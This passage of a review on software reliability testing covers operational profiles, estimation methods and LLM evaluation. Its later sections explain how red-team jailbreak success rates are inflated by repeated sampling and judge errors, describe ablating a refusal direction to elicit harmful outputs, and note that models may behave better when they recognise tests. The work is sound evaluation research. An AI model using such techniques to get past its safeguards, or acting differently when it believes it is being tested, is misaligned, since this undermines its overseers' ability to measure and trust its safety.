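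Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2016), in *RELAI testing*, combined reliability improvement and assessment in one adaptive procedure, which uses the results so far to choose the next tests and updates its reliability estimate as programmers make repairs. It also calculates how much an incomplete operational profile affects the result. On four applications, RELAI did substantially better than methods designed only for improvement or only for assessment. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues, in *Adaptive Test Case Allocation, Selection and Generation using Coverage Spectrum*, aim for high delivered reliability by using the operational profile and records of which code runs.

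### Choosing which images to label

With neural networks, it became easier to select tests with known probabilities. A hospital that wants to test an image classifier can collect thousands of its own scans as a sample of the operational profile. The oracle is the expensive part, because finding the right label for a scan may take a biopsy. The hospital therefore has to choose which scans to label, and a computer can select them with probabilities that it records.

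Li and colleagues first tried grouping the inputs by the classifier's confidence. They put the most confident 80% in one group, the next 10% in a second and the least confident 10% in a third. They took only 20% of their sample from the first group and 40% from each of the others. On handwritten digits, this reduced the variance to between 0.20 and 0.38 times that of simple random sampling. But when they swapped some training labels, so that the classifiers confidently confused certain digits, the variance rose to about three or four times that of random sampling.

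The formula for stratified estimates explains the size of this loss. If confidence is unrelated to errors, all three groups have the same error rate, and the variance is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling. The method does badly when a classifier makes errors with high confidence, which is also when the hospital most needs the test.

Their preferred method instead picks a sample whose effects on the network's last hidden layer resemble those of the whole collection. In 20 experiments, the variance of its estimates was between 0.38 and 0.71 times that of random sampling, so it needed roughly half as many labels. But it is designed to make the sample more representative, not to find failures.

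Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) designed DeepEST, the method in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, to find many failures and give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. DeepEST picks one input at a time. With a probability of 80%, it favors inputs that look likely to fail, for example because the classifier is unsure of them. Otherwise, it picks at random from the remaining inputs. The probability of every pick is therefore known. Suppose DeepEST has found seven failures in a collection of 10,000 inputs, and the next pick, which had a probability of 1/500, also fails. That pick counts as an estimated 500 failures among the remaining inputs, so this step's estimate of the failure rate is 507/10,000. If the input had passed, the estimate would have been 7/10,000. DeepEST averages the estimates from all the steps.

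Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five combinations of classifiers and images, all simple by today's standards. They labelled 200 inputs per test and repeated each test 30 times. This table compares random sampling with two versions of DeepEST, one that uses only confidence and one that also uses an input's distance from the training data. An error ratio below 1 means a lower mean squared error than random sampling.

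| Classifier and images | Failing inputs in 10,000 | Found by random sampling | Found using confidence | Found using both | Error ratio, confidence | Error ratio, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, digits | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, digits | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CN12, 10 classes of photo | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, 10 classes of photo | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
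| VGG16, 100 classes of photo | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The version that found the most failures estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling in all five cases. With only 30 repetitions, ratios between about 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance, but the ratios of 7.2 and 3.3 are too large for that. The weights are probably the reason. DeepEST picks a confident mistake almost only through its random steps, so one such mistake can raise the final failure-rate estimate by as much as 2.5 percentage points. The version that uses both kinds of information found fewer failures but was clearly more precise than random sampling in three cases.

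### Small cells around known inputs

Zhao and colleagues use stratified estimation on a much finer scale. They are concerned with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong although it gets the originals right. Because an ordinary test set contains few such inputs, they divide the input space into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They generate many inputs in each cell and measure the share that the classifier gets wrong. They then multiply each cell's error rate by its estimated share of use and add up the results.

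On three artificial data sets, where each input is a point in a square, the weighted error rates were well below the classifiers' ordinary test errors:

| Data set | Test error | Weighted error over cells |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Zhao and colleagues take the low cell error rates as evidence that the classifiers are robust, but their way of labeling the cells may explain the low rates instead. If a cell contains no known data point, they treat the classifier's most common answer there as correct, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell gets a perfect score. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest for the sparse data set.

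The paper's upper bounds also need checking. For the main example, it reports a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.0049, but its formula gives 0.0088 with that variance. The printed bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Images have too many dimensions to cover every possible input with cells, so Zhao and colleagues compressed the images to 8 or 16 numbers, divided the compressed space into cells and examined only the most heavily used ones. The weighted error was 3.7% for handwritten digits, compared with a test error of 2.4%, and 23% for photographs, compared with 8.5%. They gave no variance for these figures. They also assumed that all small variations within a cell are equally likely, although a camera may never produce most of them.

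In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose applying the same idea to debugging. They define operational adversarial examples as those relatively likely to occur in use, and argue that a limited budget should go to finding these. The tester would learn the operational profile, then choose starting points that are common and likely to be near failures. A fuzzer would search around them for natural-looking variations that fail. The developers would retrain the classifier on the failures, measure its reliability and repeat the search if necessary. The plan covers only natural variation because Zhao and colleagues consider attackers' behaviour hard to describe with a probability distribution. They had not yet tested the plan. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*,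 Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) develop the method of weighted cells further and apply it to underwater and ground vehicles.

### Rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone with access to the model can therefore calculate the exact probability of a complete response, which suits importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a particular query. Because the query is fixed and only the response varies, the model's distribution of responses takes the place of Q.

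To get harmful responses more often, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction while the model writes. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

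A version that differs too much from the original gives erratic weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or use the unsafe version to generate only the beginning of a response and the original to generate the rest. Blending also ensures that every response the original can give remains possible. They use a tenth of the queries to look for the settings that make the original's harmful responses most likely.

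They tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response to each request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random responses to each request, it answered 74% harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

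Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A set of 500 ordinary responses would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful response that rare. The method also did at least as well as ordinary sampling in tests of flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was greatest when the bad responses were rare.

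The comparison is weakest for the rarest responses, where the method would be most useful. If ten of 10,000 ordinary responses are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.0018. If none are, there is no positive estimate to compare with, and Angell and colleagues excluded such queries. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, which ordinary sampling can't check. These could be far too low if the original model can respond harmfully in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, just as the chatbot's developers could easily miss failures among ordinary requests.

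Importance sampling also doesn't correct errors by the oracle, which here is another language model that judges which responses are harmful. It estimates how often this judge would flag the original model's responses, whether or not the judge is right. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the study covers only single exchanges with models that don't reason before they answer.

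Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. For another request, the estimate for Qwen2.5 7B rose from zero to 14%.

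The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 100 requests in its original wording, then another 100 in its worst wording. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

We can therefore learn little about the model's θ from a precise estimate for one wording, because θ also depends on how often users send each query. Angell and colleagues came closer to estimating θ. They split their 7,725 rewordings at random and used the estimates for 30% of them to predict, accurately, how likely a given number of queries from the rest was to include one with a risk above a chosen level. But because the split was random, both parts contained rewordings of the same requests in similar proportions, whereas real users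 may ask different questions in different words.

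## Estimates under an uncertain operational profile

The main objection to operational testing is that nobody knows the profile, since real users may ask different questions from the ones a tester has collected. Developers can usually build an approximate profile with modest effort, but showing that it is accurate enough to support an estimate of θ is much harder.

### Building a profile

In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs breaks use down in five steps. He starts with the customers who buy the system and divides each customer's use among types of user. He divides each user type's share among the system's modes, such as normal and overloaded, and each mode's share among the functions that people want. Finally, he divides each function's share among operations, the tasks the finished program carries out.

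The shares in this example of a call-forwarding telephone service are invented. Businesses account for 60% of use, and 90% of business use comes from callers and the rest from administrators. The system is in normal mode 95% of the time. In that mode, 80% of callers make voice calls rather than send faxes, and 25% of those calls reach someone who has no pager and answers. The probability of this route is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.25, or about 0.10. Other routes, such as calls to households, lead to the same operation, and its total probability is the sum over all the routes. Musa (1999) uses a similar service as a teaching example and gives this operation a probability of 0.18.

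Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, teaches a simpler version of the method. The developers list everyone and everything that can start an operation, including other systems, and the operations each one starts. After experts review the list, the developers find out how often each operation occurs and divide by the total to get its probability. The figures can come from system logs, an earlier release, business records or the marketing department. If there are no data, Williams suggests polling experts, or grouping the rare operations and giving each the same probability.

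A typical list has 20 to several hundred operations, and each takes about half an hour of staff time. *Guidelines for statistical testing* reports Musa's estimate that an 18-month project with ten developers needs about two person-months for its profile, roughly 1% of the labor.

The result is still coarse. For the Zune's date routine, "look up the date" is a single operation with a probability of 1, which doesn't show how often the date is 31 December. On one AT&T telephone system, 20% of the operations made up 90% of use, so developers could concentrate on those. But the other operations still made up 10% of use, which is 1,000 times a θ of 0.0001.

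### How far a wrong profile can move θ

Let P be the profile that the tester assumed and Q the true one. Their *total variation distance* is

½ × the sum of |P(t) − Q(t)| over all inputs t

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Since θ is the probability of the set of failing inputs, its values under P and Q can't differ by more than this distance.

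If the distance is 0.01, a program with a θ of 0.0001 under the assumed profile could have a θ as high as 0.0101 in use. It reaches that value only if the program fails on every input whose probability the tester underestimated. This is unlikely by accident, but attackers who choose inputs deliberately can come close to it.

Usually the damage is smaller. Suppose a program has two groups of users and fails on 0.0001 of the first group's inputs and 0.02 of the second's. If the second group accounts for 1% of use, θ is

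0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000299

If its share is really 5%, θ is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001095

The distance between these profiles is 0.04, but θ rises by only 0.0008 because the groups' failure rates differ by 0.0199. But the chance of 1,000 uses without a failure still falls from 74% to 33%. A tester who assumed the 1% share and saw three failures in 10,000 tests would report a 95% interval of about 0.00006 to 0.0009, which excludes the true θ. Running more tests with the same profile would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

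If the tester has recorded each group's failure rate separately, she can correct the estimate by changing the weights, much as in the previous section's weighted estimates, but this doesn't account for inputs she left out. Even a log of 10,000 real uses has a 5% chance of missing a class of inputs that makes up 0.03% of use. If every input in that class fails, the class adds 0.0003 to θ. Usage can also change after release, as it does in chat traffic.

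There is little evidence about how large these errors are in practice. According to *Guidelines for statistical testing*, a wrong profile can in theory push the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. Some researchers expect realistic mistakes to have small effects, but according to the guidelines, testers don't have enough experience to know in advance which approximations are safe. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs study of a large industrial system, attributes differences between the system's expected reliability and its reliability in beta testing to a different operational profile.

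### A bound for mismatched profiles

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what one can still conclude from failure-free testing if the assumed profile was wrong. They consider nuclear protection systems, whose inputs fall into classes such as different kinds of incident. The tester runs *nᵢ* tests in class *i*, which makes up a share *pᵢ* of actual use, and sees no failures.

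If class i has a failure probability of qi, the chance of this result is at most e raised to the power −(q1n1 + q2n2 + …). For a 95% bound, this chance must be at least 0.05, so the sum q1n1 + q2n2 + … can't exceed 3. The worst case for users puts all of the allowed failure probability in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use, which gives

upper bound on θ = 3 × the largest value of pi/ni

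When the tests match actual use, every pi/ni equals 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula gives the usual bound of 3/N. Otherwise the bound rises in proportion to the largest ratio of a class's share of actual use to its share of the tests. If that ratio is 2, the bound doubles to 6/N.

In their example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes, with only six tests in the rarest, and the bound on θ is about 0.001. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the formula gives 0.051. The exact calculation gives 0.040, because the formula slightly overestimates the bound when a class has very few tests. A bound based on total variation distance alone would be about 0.101, so even six tests in that class lower the bound.

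Extra tests protect against this kind of error. With 300 more tests in the rarest class, a shift of ten percentage points toward any one class raises the bound to at most 0.0023. With 300 more in each of the five classes (50% more tests in total), such a shift doesn't raise the bound at all. If the tester knows nothing about the shares, each class needs enough tests to support the whole claim on its own. That takes about 15,000 tests for five classes, five times as many as with a known profile.

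Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest a less demanding rule of at least five tests in every class. With 50 very rare classes, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 that support a θ below 0.001 with 99% confidence. But five tests in a class are enough to keep the bound valid only if that class makes up no more than about 0.1% of use (5 of 4,600).

The formula also shows how little room for error a typical claim leaves. A reactor test at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used 5,000 simulated demands and a target θ of 0.001. If all 5,000 succeed, the 99% confidence bound is 0.00092. The bound stays below 0.001 only if no class is more than about 9% more common in use than in the tests. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 67%.

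The bound still depends on a correct list of classes and on realistic inputs within each one. Bishop and Povyakalo propose applying it to segments of code as well, by comparing how often each segment runs in tests and in use. The bound would then be easy to recalculate for a new customer, but this approach assumes that a segment is equally likely to fail each time it runs. The Zune's loop runs correctly on almost every date, so a large number of runs provides little evidence about the last day of a leap year.

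### Choosing tests that work for several profiles

A wrong profile usually does less harm when the aim is to improve the program. Williams gives an example with two operations that make up 90% and 10% of use. Each has ten faults, and a team has ten hours to fix them at one fault an hour. Splitting the time equally leaves five faults in each operation, so the average weighted by use is 5. Splitting it 9 to 1, in proportion to use, leaves a weighted average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Williams's example ends there, but spending all ten hours on the first operation would leave only 1.0. If the true shares are reversed, the equal split still leaves 5, while the proportional split leaves 8.2 and the concentrated one leaves 9.

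In *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013) look for a plan that avoids such bad outcomes. In their model, the tester chooses a module before each test, knowing how many defects remain in each. They work backwards from the last test to calculate the choices that give the best expected reliability under the worst profile in a given range.

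In one example, a program has 40 defects in one module and 25 in another, and the tester can run 40 tests. The first module accounts for half of use, but the tester knows only that its share is between 48% and 62%. If she knew the true share, she could reach an expected reliability of 0.481. The robust plan reaches 0.477, a loss of 0.8%. Planning for a share of 62% loses 3.4%, and planning for 56% loses only about 0.7%. Planning for the middle of the range, 55%, would probably do slightly better than the robust plan in this case, but the robust plan protects her if the true share is near one end.

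These small losses support Musa's view that even a rough profile helps to improve reliability. Ignoring the profile lowers reliability much more in another example, where a plan that minimizes the number of remaining defects reaches 0.472, compared with 0.538 for a plan that accounts for how the program is used. But Cao and colleagues assume that the tester knows how many defects there are and how easy they are to find, and that every repair works. Their method is for choosing tests and doesn't estimate θ for a program whose defects are unknown.

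### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The Bayesian methods described earlier require a prior, and assessors often disagree about which one to use. *Imprecise probability* replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports the range of resulting estimates. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses. One common prior, equivalent to having already seen two heads and two tails, puts the expected chance of heads at 5/14, or 0.36. If each of those two counts can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43.

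The same method can describe an uncertain profile. Suppose a log contains M uses, of which m belong to one group, and let s be the weight given to prior opinion, measured in uses. The group's expected share then lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). With s equal to 2, a group that never appears in 1,000 logged uses has an expected share between 0 and 0.2%. This range reflects only the effect of the prior. The ordinary 95% upper bound on the group's share, which allows for chance in the log, is 0.3%.

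### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines a model's reliability as the probability that the model completes the next n tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a stated profile. A task can include several prompts, but each must start in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. The definition therefore doesn't cover agents whose tasks depend on one another.

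The assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, divides each domain into smaller groups, and states each group's share of use. HIP-LLM estimates a success rate for each group from test results and a set of priors. Results in one coding group also influence the estimate for another, because a model's skills at related tasks are probably similar. The method then combines the estimates according to the groups' shares of use and reports an *envelope*, the range of results that the different priors produce.

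Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, all since superseded, on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions in RACE-H, which come from school reading exams. If 10% of reading tasks are RACE-H questions and the rest are BoolQ questions, its probability of a wrong answer, θ, is about 0.13. If 90% are RACE-H questions, θ is about 0.41, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row falls from 26% to 0.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so the same change raises its θ only from about 0.11 to 0.15.

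These shares are hypothetical. In the main experiment, each group's share is proportional to the number of questions in its benchmark, which makes coding 14.9% of use and reading 85.1%. The researchers say that such a profile is unsuitable for a real deployment and that they chose it to demonstrate the method and compare it with other methods.

The paper's ranking of the models is also doubtful. Based on its printed scores and shares, GPT-4o gets about 68% of all tasks right, the lowest of the four. But in the discussion of the graphs, GPT-4o ranks second and all four models score between 80% and 87%. The effect of changing the profile doesn't depend on this ranking, because it follows from GPT-4o's unequal scores.

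To see how much a wrong profile matters, the researchers also simulated a system with a known success rate of 0.586. With 1,900 test results, HIP-LLM's error was between 0.004 and 0.012 with the true profile, and between 0.011 and 0.015 with a wrong profile based on the sizes of the data sets. With ten times as many results, the wrong profile appears to give a smaller error than the true one. Those figures can't be right as printed, because with the true profile, the reported range of medians lies entirely below the reported 90% interval. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that profile errors are harmless in practice.

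### Three models and a vote

In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (November 2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to systems in which several models work together. Their example system finds a chemical's official hazard statements on the European Chemicals Agency website. Three models read images of the same page, and the system keeps every statement that at least two of them report.

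The researchers ran nine substances ten times through each model, for 270 calls, and excluded three that failed for technical reasons. They declared that substances with one hazard statement make up 20% of use and those with two or more make up 80%. No usage log supports these shares. Sorting the entries of a real log into these two groups would also be hard, because the number of hazard statements is part of what the system has to find out.

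| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, two or more | Envelope for θ | Chance of ten correct uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.036 | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082–0.126 | 26–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339–0.377 | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | | | 0.036–0.062 | 53–70% |
| Vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012–0.050 | 60–89% |

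The prediction assumes that the models fail independently, that the vote fails whenever two of them do, and that the voting step fails once in 1,000 uses. Voting protects the system against the weakest model but isn't clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting step failed in 5% of uses, the predicted envelope would be 0.083 to 0.108, about as bad as Gemini alone.

Letting the share of substances with one statement vary between 5% and 35% increases the width of the predicted envelope from 0.026 to 0.038. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that, for this range, the limited test results contribute more to the uncertainty than the profile does. If the share could be anything from 0 to 100%, however, their figures for the two groups would give an envelope from 0.001 to 0.069, and the profile would contribute more than the test results.

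The repeated runs are a more serious problem because they aren't independent. All seven of Gemini's failures came from a single substance. When the researchers counted each substance once, the envelope for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.004 and 0.335, and the predicted envelope for the vote to between 0.048 and 0.407. They also chose the nine substances for convenience, so even a perfectly measured split between the two groups wouldn't make the sample representative of the chemicals that users look up.

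### Does debug testing avoid the problem?

Defenders of operational testing can reply that debug testers make assumptions about use too, but don't state them. This is true whenever someone treats debug results as evidence of reliability. A manager who releases a program because it passed 1,000 debug tests assumes that those tests resemble use closely enough. A team that tries to minimize the number of remaining defects assumes that users will meet each defect equally often.

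Stating the assumed operational profile lets others check it. A customer who expects a different mix of tasks can enter those proportions into HIP-LLM, and a regulator can use Bishop and Povyakalo's formula to calculate how wrong the profile can be before a reliability claim fails. Neither is possible if a debug tester chose the tests by judgement and nobody recorded which classes of input they represent.

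However, a stated profile can be wrong, and readers may trust a precise figure more than they should. The reply also doesn't apply to debugging. The Zune's hang on day 366 is a failure under any profile, and a repair that adds no new failing inputs can't increase θ for any group of users. Operational testing is therefore most convincing for moderate claims that would still hold if use changed in plausible ways. To support a claim that θ is 0.0001 or less, an assessor also needs evidence about rare inputs, because failures in a class that makes up only 0.01% of use can account for the entire allowed failure probability.

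## Red-team results on AI models: what attack success and clean results measure

A red team, which can consist of people or of other models, sends a model requests that it should refuse and tries to get an answer anyway. A prompt or technique that gets past the safeguards is a *jailbreak*. Most of the vocabulary of debug testing carries over:

| Debug testing | Red teaming |
|---|---|
| Specification | The developer's policy on what the model may do |
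| Failure | A response that breaks the policy |
| Oracle | The judge, usually another model |
| Test profile, V | The choice of requests and attacks, seldom with known probabilities |
| Detection rate, d | The chance that one attempt hits a particular weakness |
| Failure rate, q | The chance that one prompt from a user hits it |
| Repair | Retraining the model or adding a filter |

An attack success rate is a kind of detection rate, so it need not be related to θ, as with the postage program. Red teams can rarely correct the rate by weighting because they don't know the probabilities of their prompts.

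### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on a *threat model*, which defines what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and in what proportions, and the conditions they work under. A red team uses a judge to approximate the definition of success and a list of requests to approximate the mix of goals. It also needs an aggregation rule to turn the results of several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the AI model stays the same.

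An attack success rate is usually a share of goals, but its name suggests a share of attacks, so the aggregation rule is easy to overlook. Suppose a red team has 100 harmful requests. Model A has a 20% chance of answering each request on any attempt. Model B always answers 20 of them and never answers the other 80.

| A request counts as a success if | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the only attempt succeeds | 20% | 20% |
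| at least one of ten attempts succeeds | 89% | 20% |
| all ten attempts succeed | almost 0 | 20% |

The second rule suits an attacker who can keep trying, while the third suits someone who wants a jailbreak that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the third, stricter rule, under which the expected success rate can only fall as the number of attempts grows.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, scored two methods by different rules. The reported success rates were 89% for the method the paper introduced and 31% for an older one. The older method, which adds a string of characters to each request, was judged on a single response per request. The new method left the request unchanged and collected 392 responses under 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and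 only that one was judged. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the rule, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The average chance of success on a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on one attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but a request with a 3% chance of success on one attempt has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49.

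They also sent 160 harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. The model answered 83% of the requests at least once. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

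Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead after 15. They explain such reversals by assuming that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still resist after N attempts is then roughly proportional to N^(−α) for large N, where a small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.4 and half of the requests resist 100 attempts, about 20% will resist 1,000.

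With 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This makes it useful for forecasting what repeated attempts can achieve, but it does not predict what will happen with users. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values apply to the chosen set of requests and may change with another.

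Errors by the judge can also create a difference between two models that are equally safe. If a is the true success rate,

expected observed rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true attack success rate, a, is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of real successes on the first model and wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of real successes on the second model and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks, the measured rate is 46%. Judges' error rates do differ between models in practice. In one study, the judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom did so with other models.

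The requests may not match the policy either. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused include one for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time on requests for political activities that OpenAI prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven.

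A comparison of two models' attack success rates can still be sound, even though neither rate estimates θ. If both models face the same attack, the same suitable requests and the same rule, and the judge is equally accurate on both, the model with the lower rate resists that attack better, unless the difference is due to chance.

### What a clean result shows

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model responds harmfully to either 0.1% or 0.05% of the kind of prompts in a benchmark. Its chance of passing 520 prompts, the number in the well-known benchmark AdvBench, is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower rate. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher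 one a probability of 44% after a clean result.

The same clean result is much more informative if harm is more common. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur correctly concludes that benchmarks of this size are adequate for common kinds of harm and far too small for rare ones, but the ratio depends on which rates one compares. The 520 clean prompts that barely distinguish 0.1% from 0.05% are strong evidence for 0.05% over 1%, with a ratio of 0.007.

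Kaur also writes that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Kaur notes that one failure can also favor the lower rate. It does here, because a model that fails on 1% of prompts should fail about five times in 520. Both results therefore support the same conclusion, and the 1.4 figure does not mean that a clean result outweighs a failure. When 0.1% is compared with 0.05%, one failure favors the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54.

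The usual formula for failure-free tests gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57% after 520 clean prompts, or about one failure in 174. This bound holds only for prompts like those in the benchmark, and only if the prompts are independent. Benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If each template has m prompts and the correlation between their results is ρ, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ roughly corrects for this. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2%.

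The failure rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's published test of Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response that evaluators rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, between four and 20 responses were bad, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. The published figures therefore support a precise estimate for prompts but only a range for responses, which are what users receive.

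Skilled red teams usually adjust each prompt after reading the reply to the last one, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. An expert who misunderstands how a safeguard works may write 100 prompts that all fail for the same reason. A second independent trial has to start from the beginning, for example with another expert who knows nothing of what the first one learned.

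One campaign can nevertheless provide more evidence than thousands of benchmark prompts. How much depends on its chance of success against an unsafe model and its chance against a safe one. Kaur's illustrative figures show how far an unsuccessful campaign should lower the odds that the model is unsafe:

| Chance of success, unsafe model | Chance of success, safe model | Odds after one unsuccessful campaign | Odds after five |
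|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | divided by 9 | divided by 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | divided by 1.5 | divided by 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | unchanged | unchanged |

A benchmark that had to distinguish failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match one campaign in the first row. The method in the last row breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, so its results don't help to tell them apart. All three methods succeed against unsafe models 90% of the time, so that figure alone doesn't show how good a test is.

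A red team can estimate its chance of breaking an unsafe model by attacking one that it knows to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. Without this figure, nobody knows how likely a clean campaign was to find a weakness, which is the same problem that Bertolino and Strigini discussed for clean debug tests. The estimate may be too high for the model under test if that model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say has become more common. The chance of breaking a safe model is even harder to estimate, because the red team first needs a model that everyone agrees is safe.

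### From test prompts to failures in deployment

Benchmark prompts don't look much like ordinary use. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. When a neural network compared meanings instead, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either represents ordinary use.

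Like clean debug tests of the postage program, a clean benchmark result puts no upper limit on θ unless we assume some link between its prompts and real ones. However, Kaur compared the benchmarks only with ordinary conversations. They may be much closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

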